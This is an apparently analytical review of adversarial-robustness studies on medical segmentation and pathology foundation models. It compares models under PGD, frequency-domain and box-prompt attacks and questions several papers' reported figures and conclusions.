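In 2019, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with $m = 8$ took 785 minutes to train and kept 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. A network trained on seven-step PGD took 5,418 minutes and kept 45.8%. Their clean accuracies were 86.0% and 87.3%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) is a recent example of a paper that uses the faster method.

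Daza and colleagues trained ROG on clean images and then fine-tuned it with free adversarial training, using ε = 8/255 and $m = 5$. They reported generally better robustness across the ten tasks and no major loss of clean Dice on most of them.

The size of that ε is uncertain because the paper doesn't specify whether it applies before or after the team standardised each scan's clipped intensities to zero mean and unit variance. If it applies after, 8/255 is about 3% of a standard deviation. For roughly normal intensities, the clipped range spans about 5.2 standard deviations, so ε would be about 1.6 grey levels instead of 8.

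### Three matched tasks out of ten

The clean Dice scores below come from the competition's test server in 2021.

| Task | nnU-Net | ROG | nnU-Net's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Pancreas | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Heart | 0.93 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Prostate | 0.83 | 0.79 | 4 |
| Hepatic vessel | 0.66 | 0.62 | 4 |
| Brain tumour | 0.61 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Spleen | 0.96 | 0.88 | 8 |
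| Liver | 0.84 | 0.75 | 9 |
| Colon | 0.56 | 0.46 | 10 |
| Lung | 0.69 | 0.36 | 33 |

The paper gives overall means of 0.75 for nnU-Net and 0.69 for ROG, though nnU-Net's ten rounded scores average 0.76. The models are matched to within two points on the hippocampus, the pancreas and the heart.

Even these matches are uncertain. The test-server scores seem to come from ROG with ordinary training, but the claim of robustness is based on the adversarially trained version, whose clean scores the paper shows only as curves. nnU-Net's scores come from an ensemble of several networks, and the paper doesn't specify whether the team attacked the whole ensemble or one member. The team also made its design choices using the pancreas task and one other, so ROG may do unusually well on the pancreas.

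The larger problem is that the paper gives no robustness gap for any of the three tasks. It plots ROG's Dice under attack for each task, but shows nnU-Net's only as a single curve without numbers.

The most detailed comparison uses a set of liver images, which Daza and colleagues attacked with five steps of AutoPGD at 8/255. ROG's outlines barely changed, while nnU-Net's broke up and its tumour outline disappeared. nnU-Net's false outlines tended to follow high-contrast edges, which the team took as a sign of a bias in the model's training data or small filters.

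The liver is a poor choice for a matched comparison because the models' clean scores on that task are 9 points apart, although their outlines looked similar on the clean images shown. Daza and colleagues also found that adversarial training helped most with large structures such as the liver, so the pictures might have been less striking for a small or irregular target.

### Architecture or training

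The paper doesn't specify which ROG appears in the liver images, but it is almost certainly the adversarially trained one. In 2021, the same kind of attack reduced the average Dice of an ordinarily trained ROG from 0.738 to 0.122, so its outlines are unlikely to have stayed intact. If so, the images compare an adversarially trained ROG with an ordinary nnU-Net, and the difference could come from architecture, training or both.

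An adversarially trained nnU-Net would distinguish between the two explanations. Daza and colleagues didn't train one, because nnU-Net needs several models per task and adversarial training multiplies the computation required. Two other studies kept the architecture fixed and changed only the training.

In *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used one 3D network to segment the pancreas in 305 CT scans. Their attack took five gradient-sign steps and could change each voxel by 3% of the intensity range, or about 10 Hounsfield units.

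Ma and Liang (2022), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs*, trained nnU-Net on 2D slices from three of the Decathlon's tasks and attacked it with 100 steps of PGD. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training at fixed noise levels, and an adaptive method that gives each training image its own noise level. The adaptive method raises an image's level while the network still segments the image well under attack and lowers it otherwise.

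The 2020 and 2022 results below are average Dice. For the hippocampus, the average is over slices and the attack's noise level is 6.

| Study and task | Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, pancreas | ordinary | 0.878 | 0.020 |
| | adversarial | 0.791 | 0.660 |
| Ma and Liang, hippocampus | ordinary | 0.759 | 0.038 |
| | adversarial, noise level 1 | 0.751 | 0.419 |
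| | adversarial, adaptive | 0.785 | 0.675 |

Training alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the liver images. Ma and Liang's first two hippocampus networks are a matched pair, with clean scores 0.8 points apart and a robustness gap of 38 points. In Li and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training lowered clean Dice by 8.8 points, so their networks aren't matched.

Ma and Liang's noise levels can't be converted directly into ε because they limited the perturbation's total length (the square root of the summed squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel. A length of 6 spread evenly over a slice of 56 × 40 pixels changes each pixel by about 0.13. If they attacked the images after nnU-Net's usual standardisation, that is about an eighth of a standard deviation, or about four times the per-pixel limit used to train ROG, on the same scale.

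ROG's lattice could still provide some benefit. The closest test would compare ROG with nnU-Net when both have ordinary training. Daza and colleagues' curve includes that pair, but they don't discuss the comparison in the text.

### Five attack steps

Five iterations are very few for AutoPGD, which adjusts its step size during the run. On Croce and Hein's schedule, it first checks whether to halve the step size after 22 iterations of a 100-iteration run, and after two iterations of a five-iteration run. Daza and colleagues also tried up to 20 iterations at 8/255, but put those results in a supplement.

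Five attack steps were enough to break the ordinary networks, and more steps could only have lowered their scores. But a longer attack on the adversarially trained ROG might have found adversarial examples that five steps missed, so its robustness may be overestimated. In 2023, Halmosi and Jelasity found this kind of overestimate in supposedly robust networks for street scenes.

Ma and Liang's results show that a short attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. On the hippocampus at noise level 10, the ordinary nnU-Net had a Dice of 0.387 under a ten-step attack but only 0.0015 under the 100-step attack.

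On heart MRI, the short attack even led to the wrong ranking. Averaged over three noise levels in 2022, the ordinary nnU-Net scored 0.632 under the ten-step attack, slightly above the 0.620 of a version adversarially trained at the highest noise level. Under the 100-step attack, the ordinary network scored 0.246 and the adversarially trained one 0.575. The test set had only three hearts, but a difference of 33 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

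Nobody seems to have published a later attack on ROG. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) compared six 3D networks under several attacks, but included neither ROG nor nnU-Net.

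## Six 3D segmentation models on four CT and MRI datasets

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024), Malik, Saeed and colleagues compared two CNNs, two transformer-based models and two models based on Mamba, a newer design for handling long sequences. On abdominal CT scans, a transformer and a Mamba model had almost the same clean Dice score but differed by 24 points under the PGD attack. On head and neck tumours, the same attack reduced all six models to nearly the same score.

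According to the paper's abstract, transformers are the most robust of the three families and Mamba models are the most vulnerable. The abdominal CT results support the claim about transformers, but a CNN, rather than a Mamba model, was the least robust on average under white-box attacks.

### Models, datasets and the ASR-D score

UNet and SegResNet are CNNs. UNETR and SwinUNETR encode the scan with a transformer and produce the mask with convolutional layers. The two UMamba models are CNNs with added Mamba layers, which process the image features as one long sequence, updating a running summary at each position. UMamba-B has these layers only at its lowest resolution, while UMamba-E has them throughout its encoder.

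BTCV has 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 labelled organs. AbdomenCT-1k has 1,112 abdominal scans with labels for the liver, kidneys, spleen and pancreas. ACDC has 150 heart MRI scans with three labelled structures, and Hecktor has 524 CT/PET scans of head and neck cancer with two kinds of labelled tumour. The team trained all six models from scratch, so differences in pretraining can't explain the results.

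They measured the damage with a score called ASR-D, the average absolute change in Dice over $N$ test scans:

$$\text{ASR-D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big|\,\text{Dice}(x_k) - \text{Dice}(x'_k)\,\big|,$$

where $x_k$ is a clean scan and $x'_k$ its attacked version. "ASR" stands for attack success rate, but the score isn't a share of images. A model that falls from 0.80 to 0.50 on every scan has an ASR-D of 30 points.

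ASR-D is misleading when an attack ruins every model's output. A model whose Dice score falls from 0.90 to 0.20 gets a worse ASR-D than one whose score falls from 0.75 to 0.20, although both end up equally useless. Comparing Dice scores after the attack is safer.

### CosPGD

The pixel attacks were FGSM, PGD and CosPGD, all with a budget of 8/255. PGD and CosPGD took 20 steps.

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, designed their attack to fix a weakness of PGD on segmentation models. PGD raises the sum of the losses at all pixels. With a cross-entropy loss, it can keep raising that sum at pixels that are already wrong while other pixels stay correct. CosPGD weights each pixel's loss $L_i$ by how well the prediction still agrees with the truth:

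$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x \sum_i \cos(p_i, y_i)\, L_i\Big).$$

Here $p_i$ lists the class probabilities at pixel $i$, and $y_i$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Their cosine similarity, which is the pixel's weight, equals the correct class's probability divided by the length of $p_i$. With two classes, a pixel where the correct class has a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.99, and a pixel where it has a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.11. Each step therefore concentrates on the pixels that are still classified correctly. The rest of the step is the same as in PGD.

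CosPGD's weighting made little difference in Malik and colleagues' 2024 study. PGD and CosPGD scores were within 2 points of each other in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. This is probably because the attacks used a Dice-based loss, which increases little when an already misclassified voxel becomes more wrong.

### VAFA, an attack by compression

The Volumetric Adversarial Frequency Attack (VAFA) comes from Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*. It removes information from a scan, much as JPEG compression does to a photograph, and adjusts the compression to do as much harm as possible. Malik and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds with these steps:

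1. Divide the scan into cubes of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to each cube. This describes the cube as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail, with one coefficient per wave.
3. Divide each coefficient by its own entry in a table, round the result to a whole number and multiply by the entry again.
4. Turn the coefficients back into voxels and reassemble the scan.
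5. Run the model and calculate the Dice loss, minus a penalty for visible differences from the original scan.
6. Raise or lower each table entry by 1, whichever increases that total, and keep the entry between 1 and a limit, $q_{\max}$.

All entries start at 1. With an entry of 20, a coefficient of 47 becomes 40, because 47/20 = 2.35 rounds to 2, and 2 × 20 = 40. A coefficient of 9 becomes 0, and that wave disappears from the scan.

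VAFA has no ε. Malik and colleagues set $q_{\max}$ to 30, which limits the compression but not the change to any one voxel, so the VAFA and PGD scores don't come from attacks of equal strength. VAFA's effect also depends heavily on cube size. In Hanif and colleagues' 2023 tests with $q_{\max} = 20$, UNETR's Dice fell from 0.743 to 0.562 with cubes 8 voxels wide and to 0.324 with cubes 32 voxels wide.

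### SwinUNETR and UMamba-B on BTCV

These two are the most closely matched transformer and Mamba models on BTCV. The 2024 results below are Dice scores under white-box attack.

| Attack | Strength | SwinUNETR | UMamba-B | SwinUNETR's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.781 | 0.784 | −0.3 |
| FGSM | 4/255 | 0.668 | 0.652 | 1.6 |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 0.588 | 0.586 | 0.2 |
| PGD | 4/255 | 0.664 | 0.560 | 10.3 |
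| PGD | 8/255 | 0.541 | 0.301 | 24.0 |
| CosPGD | 8/255 | 0.529 | 0.310 | 22.0 |
| VAFA | $q_{\max}$ = 20 | 0.542 | 0.682 | −14.0 |
| VAFA | $q_{\max}$ = 30 | 0.243 | 0.167 | 7.7 |

At 8/255, SwinUNETR lost 24.0 points under PGD and UMamba-B lost 48.3. (The 24.0 comes from the paper's more detailed tables; its main table gives 23.1.) Testing with FGSM alone would have shown no gap between the two models.

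The two VAFA rows favour different models, but the row for $q_{\max} = 20$ is suspicious. In the published algorithm, table entries start at 1 and change by 1 per round, so none can exceed 21 after 20 rounds. Limits of 20 and 30 should therefore give almost the same attack. They did on ACDC and AbdomenCT-1k, where the white-box scores differ by less than 3 points for every model. On BTCV, however, UMamba-B's score fell from 0.682 at a limit of 20 to 0.167 at 30. The team may have used other settings for the BTCV run at 20, such as smaller cubes, but whatever the cause, the weaker version of VAFA reversed the order of the two models.

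PGD may also overstate SwinUNETR's robustness. On the two abdominal datasets, 20 steps of PGD lowered the transformers' scores by only 3 to 7 points more than one step of FGSM did, compared with 17 to 40 points more for the other four models. The transformers may resist these attacks better, or PGD may have failed to find the most damaging perturbations. Perturbations transferred from other models damaged SwinUNETR's performance far less than those computed on SwinUNETR itself, so there is no clear sign of gradient masking. But Malik and colleagues did not run an attack with more steps or a gradient-free attack, which could settle the question.

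### All six models

The 2024 Dice scores below are for white-box attacks at 8/255, or $q_{\max} = 30$ for VAFA.

| Dataset | Attack | UNet | SegResNet | UNETR | SwinUNETR | UMamba-B | UMamba-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | None | 0.757 | 0.808 | 0.725 | 0.781 | 0.784 | 0.771 |
| | FGSM | 0.495 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.588 | 0.586 | 0.536 |
| | PGD | 0.321 | 0.201 | 0.480 | 0.541 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
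| | VAFA | 0.195 | 0.220 | 0.267 | 0.243 | 0.167 | 0.165 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | None | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.714 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.781 |
| | FGSM | 0.469 | 0.507 | 0.485 | 0.535 | 0.514 | 0.488 |
| | PGD | 0.291 | 0.174 | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.182 | 0.236 |
| | VAFA | 0.209 | 0.177 | 0.223 | 0.254 | 0.150 | 0.139 |
| Hecktor | None | 0.739 | 0.747 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.735 | 0.722 |
| | FGSM | 0.438 | 0.477 | 0.449 | 0.438 | 0.502 | 0.472 |
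| | PGD | 0.341 | 0.330 | 0.349 | 0.341 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| | VAFA | 0.443 | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.444 | 0.493 | 0.448 |
| ACDC | None | 0.855 | 0.897 | 0.764 | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.809 |
| | FGSM | 0.556 | 0.666 | 0.332 | 0.561 | 0.726 | 0.517 |
| | PGD | 0.214 | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.217 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| | VAFA | 0.499 | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.484 | 0.534 | 0.516 |

The BTCV result also holds on AbdomenCT-1k, with separately trained models and far more scans. SwinUNETR and UMamba-B differ by 1.8 points on clean scans, but SwinUNETR leads by 28.8 points under PGD. SegResNet and UMamba-B differ by only 0.2 points on clean scans and score almost the same under PGD.

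On Hecktor, the six models' clean scores are within 3.1 points of each other. Under PGD, the models lose 37 to 42 points and finish between 0.330 and 0.349, which is probably the lowest score the attack could produce. Hanif and colleagues averaged Dice over all classes, including the background, and Malik and colleagues' code is based on theirs. Hecktor has three classes, counting the background, so a model that misses every tumour but gets the background right would score about 1/3. If Malik and colleagues also averaged this way, PGD erased nearly all correct tumour voxels for every model, and the models look equally robust only because they all failed.

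The same reasoning gives a floor of about 1/4 on ACDC, which has four classes, and all six models finish at or slightly below it under PGD. This explains why FGSM and PGD seem to rank the models so differently on this dataset. Measured by ASR-D, UNETR is the least robust model under FGSM, with a loss of 43.2 points, and the most robust under PGD, with a loss of 54.1. But UNETR had the lowest clean score, so it could lose the fewest points before reaching the floor. SegResNet had the highest clean score and the largest loss.

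FGSM is more informative on ACDC and Hecktor because it leaves the scores above the floor. UMamba-B scored highest under FGSM on both datasets. It beat SegResNet by 6.0 points on ACDC, although its clean score was 1.4 points lower, and it beat UNet by 6.4 points on Hecktor, where its clean score was 0.4 points lower. However, FGSM is a weak attack, and PGD at half the budget brought most of the models close to the floor.

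### Whether Mamba models are the most vulnerable

In 2024, SegResNet had the highest ASR-D averaged over the four attacks and four datasets, losing 47.0 points. UMamba-B lost 43.8, UNet 42.5, UMamba-E 42.4, SwinUNETR 36.5 and UNETR 34.2. The body of the paper describes CNNs as the least robust under white-box attack, which contradicts the abstract's general claim about Mamba.

The paper's HD95 averages rank UMamba-B last, but only because of what appears to be a typo. The main table lists SegResNet's HD95 increase under CosPGD on BTCV as 18.60, while the transfer table lists it as 88.60, which matches the underlying scores. Using 88.60 raises SegResNet's average from 48.6 to 53.0, above UMamba-B's 51.8, which puts SegResNet last instead.

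These averages are a poor way to rank the families. They count PGD and CosPGD separately, although the two attacks gave almost the same results, and they include the datasets on which every model scored at or near the minimum.

The Mamba layers also probably have little to do with UMamba's results. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained UMamba-B with and without its Mamba layers, and clean Dice differed by less than 0.3 points on each of six datasets. Without those layers, UMamba-B is a CNN with residual connections, like SegResNet, and UMamba and SegResNet had similar scores under PGD on AbdomenCT-1k. UMamba's vulnerability may therefore come from its convolutional layers. Attacking the version without Mamba layers would test this directly.

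### Transfer attacks

Malik and colleagues also tested the adversarial images made with each model on the other five. The table below gives the average loss in Dice points from their 2024 results, first for the model used to make the images and then for the other five. The averages for the other five are recalculated from the published results.

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 21.9 / 5.2 | 41.5 / 3.0 | 56.2 / 40.8 |
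| AbdomenCT-1k | 28.0 / 8.3 | 47.9 / 5.0 | 58.7 / 45.7 |
| ACDC | 28.2 / 5.3 | 61.5 / 3.9 | 33.0 / 25.7 |
| Hecktor | 26.8 / 14.1 | 38.9 / 11.6 | 26.7 / 8.4 |

Pixel attacks barely transferred between models on three of the datasets, while VAFA kept most of its effect. On the fourth, Hecktor, both FGSM and PGD transferred better than VAFA, and PGD images made using UMamba-B lowered SegResNet's score by 25 points.

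The abstract's claim about Mamba is consistent with the VAFA transfer results on abdominal CT, where the two UMamba models lost the most on average. On BTCV, SwinUNETR had an average Dice of 0.458 on VAFA images from the four other models, and UMamba-B had 0.316. This gap of 14.2 points is almost twice the white-box VAFA gap. But on ACDC, UNet lost the most, and on Hecktor, the matched pair's VAFA scores differed by less than 2 points.

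VAFA may transfer well because it acts partly as a general degradation of the scan. On ACDC, UMamba-E lost 29.3 points when the attacker had full access to it, and nearly as many, 27.2 to 29.1, when the attacker used a different model. SegResNet, however, lost 35.2 points to VAFA images made using SegResNet itself and only 14 to 19 to those made using other models. Malik and colleagues suggested that frequency changes affect patterns that many models rely on, and found that the gradual, low-frequency part of the perturbation caused most of the damage. They didn't compress scans with a random table, which would show how much of the damage comes from the attack's optimization and how much from compression itself.

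### SAM-Med3D

Malik and colleagues tested a seventh model, SAM-Med3D, only with transferred images. It is a foundation model, trained on a large, varied collection of scans for use on many tasks. They concluded that this training made it more robust than models trained on a single dataset.

The paper didn't report clean scores for SAM-Med3D, so the model's losses can only be estimated. Its best Dice score under a pixel attack can stand in for its clean score, because those attacks seem to have had little effect on the model. On that basis, SAM-Med3D lost about 7 points under VAFA on each abdominal dataset in 2024. UNETR, the most robust of the other six models under transferred VAFA, lost 26 and 31 points.

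The advantage doesn't extend to the other datasets. On ACDC, SAM-Med3D lost about 18 points, more than SegResNet's 17. On Hecktor, it scored only 0.35 to 0.40 under every attack, about half the other models' clean scores, so it probably segmented these tumours badly even without an attack.

The test also favoured SAM-Med3D because it was attacked only with perturbations made on other models, which had different designs and training data. SAM-Med3D also needs a prompt, such as a click on the organ, which can help it find a structure that the other models have to locate unaided. The paper doesn't describe the prompts.

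### Defences against frequency attacks

Training on pixel attacks gives limited protection against VAFA. In 2023, Hanif and colleagues adversarially trained one UNETR with PGD and another with VAFA, and their clean Dice scores on BTCV were 0.735 and 0.747. Under PGD at 4/255, they scored 0.655 and 0.648. Under VAFA, the model trained with PGD scored 0.425 and the one trained with VAFA scored 0.663. The two models have the same architecture, yet the gap between them under VAFA is about three times the gap between SwinUNETR and UMamba-B.

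The results for a newer transformer, UNETR++, are harder to explain. Adversarial training with PGD lowered its Dice under PGD attack from 0.775 to 0.678, although such training should raise it. Its clean Dice also fell, from 0.847 to 0.754, so the training may have gone badly.

Cleaning up the input may not stop frequency attacks either. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) tested three defences, including denoising, that change how a trained UNet processes an image. Preprocessing partly offset the damage from a pixel attack, but no defence reduced the damage from a frequency attack.

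### Twelve test scans and no repeated runs

Malik and colleagues' BTCV split leaves only 12 scans for testing. Isensee and colleagues found in 2024 that BTCV is too noisy to rank segmentation methods reliably. Each method's Dice score had an average standard deviation of 2.39 points when trained on five different splits, slightly more than the 2.24 points between methods. *MedNeXt-v2* (2025) calls BTCV "small but popular" but uses it only for preliminary checks.

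SwinUNETR and UMamba-B might not have similar clean scores if trained differently. Isensee and colleagues trained both within the nnU-Net framework, and UMamba-B's clean Dice on BTCV was 4.6 points higher. Someone using that framework would have to weigh UMamba-B's higher clean accuracy against SwinUNETR's possible advantage under attack.

Malik and colleagues report one result for each model and dataset, with no repeated runs or error bars. Robustness can vary much more between runs than clean accuracy, as it did in Rodriguez and colleagues' tests on skin images. A gap of a few points between two of the six segmentation models is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust. The 24-point gap on BTCV is more credible because a similar one appeared on AbdomenCT-1k.

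### Other evidence on Mamba and frequency attacks

Mamba ranks better in tests on everyday photographs. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) found that VMamba, a Mamba-based classifier, was more robust than transformers to adversarial attacks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), the smallest VMamba kept 5.2% accuracy at 2/255, while three ViTs kept 0.2% to 1.3%. At 4/255, every model in that comparison was below 0.3%. VMamba and UMamba have little in common beyond their Mamba layers, which is another reason not to attribute UMamba's results to those layers.

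*A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models for Multi-task 3D Brain Tumor Segmentation from Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) found that the newer Mamba models SegMamba and SegMambaV2 had the best overall results on two datasets of clean scans, ahead of CNNs and transformers. It didn't test them under adversarial attack.

Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2025) introduced a newer frequency attack in *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*. It changes the low, middle or high frequencies of a 3D scan continuously, without VAFA's rounding. They reported that it transfers better between models and requires less computation.

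## Foundation models for segmentation and pathology

Foundation models are large networks that can be reused for many tasks. Some, like SAM-Med3D, are promptable segmenters, which outline whatever structure the user marks. Pathology foundation models convert small tiles of a tissue slide into lists of numbers, called features, which a simple classifier can use to identify the tissue.

Foundation models for segmentation and for pathology both show robustness gaps between models with similar clean scores. Two promptable segmenters scored almost the same on one dataset but differed by 10 points when a search picked the worst plausible box prompt for each. Two pathology models with clean accuracies less than a point apart differed by 23 points under one noise pattern made on a third model.

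### Boxes as a source of error

Many promptable segmenters are based on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023 for everyday photographs. Its image encoder turns the picture into features, a prompt encoder does the same for the user's box or click, and a small decoder combines the two into a mask. MedSAM and SAM-Med2D are versions of SAM trained further on medical images.

Developers usually test these models with the tight box, the smallest rectangle that contains the true mask. A real user doesn't have that mask. Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *BREPS*, measured how much worse the predicted masks get when the box is roughly right. Their attack moves the box's four coordinates and doesn't change the image, so it has no ε.

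They first asked 2,500 people to draw boxes on 500 images, 150 of them medical. Each participant saw the image for three seconds and the target region for another three, then drew the box without the region highlighted. This gave 50 boxes per image. Half the participants used phones, and their boxes were less accurate.

The scores are intersection over union (IoU), the area that two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. A partly correct mask scores lower on IoU than on Dice. For a single mask, Dice = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so an IoU of 47% corresponds to a Dice score of 0.64.

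### How the search keeps boxes realistic

Without some restraint, the search would simply move the box off the organ. Moskalenko and colleagues therefore measured how far each box $B$ is from the tight one:

$$X = 1 - \text{IoU} + \frac{d^2}{c^2} + \alpha v.$$

Here the IoU is between the two boxes, $d$ is the distance between their centres, $c$ is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that encloses both, and $\alpha v$ is a penalty for the wrong proportions. The tight box has an $X$ of 0. They then fitted a gamma distribution to the $X$ values of the boxes people had drawn, which gives a probability density $p(X)$. The search looks for the box that minimizes

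$$\text{Dice}(B) - 0.1 \ln p(X),$$

where $\text{Dice}(B)$ is the score of the mask that the model produces from that box. It starts from the tight box and takes 50 gradient steps. A second search with the Dice term reversed looks for the best box.

The fitted density peaks at an $X$ of about 0.095. A box with the right centre and proportions has this $X$ if it is 5% too wide and too tall. If it is 41% too wide and too tall, $X$ is 0.5 and the density is about an eighth of its peak. Since 0.1 × ln 8 is about 0.2, the search selects the larger box over the smaller one only if it lowers Dice by at least 0.2 more.

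The search therefore penalizes unrealistic boxes but does not exclude them, which matters when comparing models. If an unlikely box ruins one model's mask, the damage outweighs the penalty and the search keeps the box. Unlikely boxes do less damage to a more robust model, so the search is less likely to select them. The two models may then be tested on boxes of different plausibility, which would widen the measured gap between them.

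The team also drew random boxes from the fitted distribution and couldn't distinguish them statistically from people's boxes (p = 0.39). That supports the distribution but doesn't show that the worst boxes are typical. The distribution gives all boxes with the same $X$ equal probability, whether they cut into the organ or leave a margin around it.

### SAM-Med2D and MedSAM

MedScribble contains 56 images from several medical datasets, ACDC contains heart MRI, and BUID contains breast ultrasound. The table gives IoU in percent. The last column comes from the drawing study, which used 50 images per dataset.

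| Dataset | Model | Tight box | Worst box found | Best box found | People's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedScribble | SAM-Med2D | 46.65 | 32.43 | 53.35 | 39.64 |
| | MedSAM | 46.75 | 42.41 | 47.38 | 49.19 |
| ACDC | SAM-Med2D | 75.07 | 17.48 | 78.68 | 73.89 |
| | MedSAM | 70.95 | 58.09 | 71.57 | 40.25 |
| BUID | SAM-Med2D | 71.92 | 12.48 | 79.40 | 41.55 |
| | MedSAM | 66.86 | 56.61 | 68.14 | 63.37 |

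With tight boxes, SAM-Med2D and MedSAM score nearly the same only on MedScribble, where they differ by 0.1 points. With the worst boxes on that dataset, SAM-Med2D loses 14.2 points and MedSAM loses 4.3, so SAM-Med2D trails by 10.0 points. On ACDC and BUID, SAM-Med2D leads by 4 to 5 points with tight boxes but trails by 41 and 44 points with the worst ones.

Boxes drawn by people separate the two matched models almost as well as the attack does. With these boxes, MedSAM leads by 9.6 points on MedScribble, so the models are equal only when the box is calculated from the correct segmentation. A test with ordinary users would have revealed the difference without an adversarial search. On BUID, MedSAM leads by 21.8 points with boxes drawn by people.

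On ACDC the order reverses, and SAM-Med2D leads by 33.6 points with boxes drawn by people. MedSAM scores 18 points lower with these boxes than with the supposedly worst ones. The ACDC results are also inconsistent for the smallest version of the original SAM, which scored 28.5% with tight boxes in the attack test and 89.8% in the drawing study. According to the paper, the drawing study used 50 of the 100 ACDC examples in the attack test. If half the examples average 89.8%, the whole set can't average less than 44.9%, so at least one set of ACDC scores must be wrong or come from different data.

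The MedScribble scores look more reliable, although one summary figure is wrong. The paper lists a difference of 19.88 points between MedSAM's scores with the best and worst boxes, but those scores differ by only 4.97. The same figure appears in another model's row, so it is probably a copying error. It raises MedSAM's average difference over the three datasets from 10.0 to 14.97 points, which is still the smallest average of the three medical models tested.

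The search may also have missed worse boxes, because it follows gradients and can stop at a local optimum. MedSAM's small performance losses are therefore a lower limit on the damage a plausible box could do.

### Other tests of prompts

Prompts from trained users reduce accuracy much less than prompts found by a worst-case search. In *Prompting with the human-touch*, Magg, ter Wee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 medical students to mark bones and implants on CT slices, after training and written feedback. The students' boxes had a median IoU of 90.6% with tight bounding boxes. Models that segment one slice at a time lost about 2 points of Dice on average with the students' prompts instead of ideal ones.

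Two models that scored almost the same with ideal prompts still differed more with the students' prompts. With an ideal box and centre point, the smallest SAM 2.1 (a newer general-purpose SAM) had a Dice score of 0.918, and MedicoSAM, a medical version of SAM, had 0.913. With the students' prompts they scored 0.897 and 0.865, so the gap grew from 0.6 to 3.1 points. Bones have clear edges on CT, so the gap might be larger for a tumour with a blurred outline.

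One study contradicts MedSAM's good result. Germani, Nyangoh-Timoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Dependence to Evaluate Segmentation Reliability in Gynecological MRI*, estimated the smallest shift or resizing of a box that noticeably changes the mask. On their scale, this averaged 0.01 on both datasets for MobileSAM, a compact version of SAM. For MedSAM it averaged 0.003 on one dataset and 0.0001 on the other, so MedSAM was more sensitive. Moskalenko and colleagues found the opposite for these two models on MedScribble and BUID.

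The two models in the pelvic MRI comparison did not score the same on clean data. MedSAM's Dice scores were 0.33 for the bladder and 0.80 for the uterus, while MobileSAM's were 0.81 and 0.86. Germani and colleagues used a small network to predict the sensitivities, and the smallest change they tried when preparing its training data was 0.005. Both of MedSAM's predicted sensitivities are below that, so they are hard to trust.

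MedSAM tolerates imprecise boxes but does poorly when prompted with points. In *RobustMedSAM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave it three points inside the target and measured an average Dice score of 0.20 on clean images, compared with 0.62 for the original SAM. They attribute the low score to MedSAM's training, which used only boxes.

### One noise pattern for every slide

PGD normally computes a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image, including images created after the pattern was made. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made such patterns for tissue slides in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. The journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026), added more datasets, models and defences.

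The attack targets the features and doesn't need to know the diagnosis. The team started with a blank pattern and 900 tiles of bowel tissue, 100 from each of nine tissue classes, and repeated these steps:

1. Add the pattern to five tiles, but hide a random half of its blocks.
2. Run the original and altered tiles through the foundation model, whose weights stay fixed.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each tile's two feature vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way.
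4. Change the pattern slightly to lower the similarity, and keep every value within 20 grey levels of zero.

Hiding blocks stops the attack from relying on an arrangement that works only on the source model. For the same reason, the team ignored the part of the gradient that passes through self-attention. Both measures weakened the attack on the source model and strengthened it on other models. Ten passes through the 900 tiles took about 13 minutes on one graphics card.

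The seven main targets were UNI2-h, Prov-GigaPath, Virchow, Virchow2, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini, all vision transformers. For each, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from clean tiles, then tested it on 7,180 tiles from 50 other patients. They later tested CONCH, which links pathology images with text. The results below are for a pattern made on UNI2-h.

| Model | Type of attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
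|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | white-box | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | transfer | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | transfer | 96.42% | 48.69% |
| CONCH | transfer | 95.6% | 78.9% |

The first three models have clean accuracies within a point of each other, but the pattern used to attack UNI2-h was made using its own weights, so its score under attack isn't comparable with the others. Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath make a fairer comparison. Their clean accuracies differ by 0.8 points, while their accuracies under attack differ by 23.2 points. CONCH is also within a point of Prov-GigaPath on clean tiles, and its accuracy under attack is 30 points higher.

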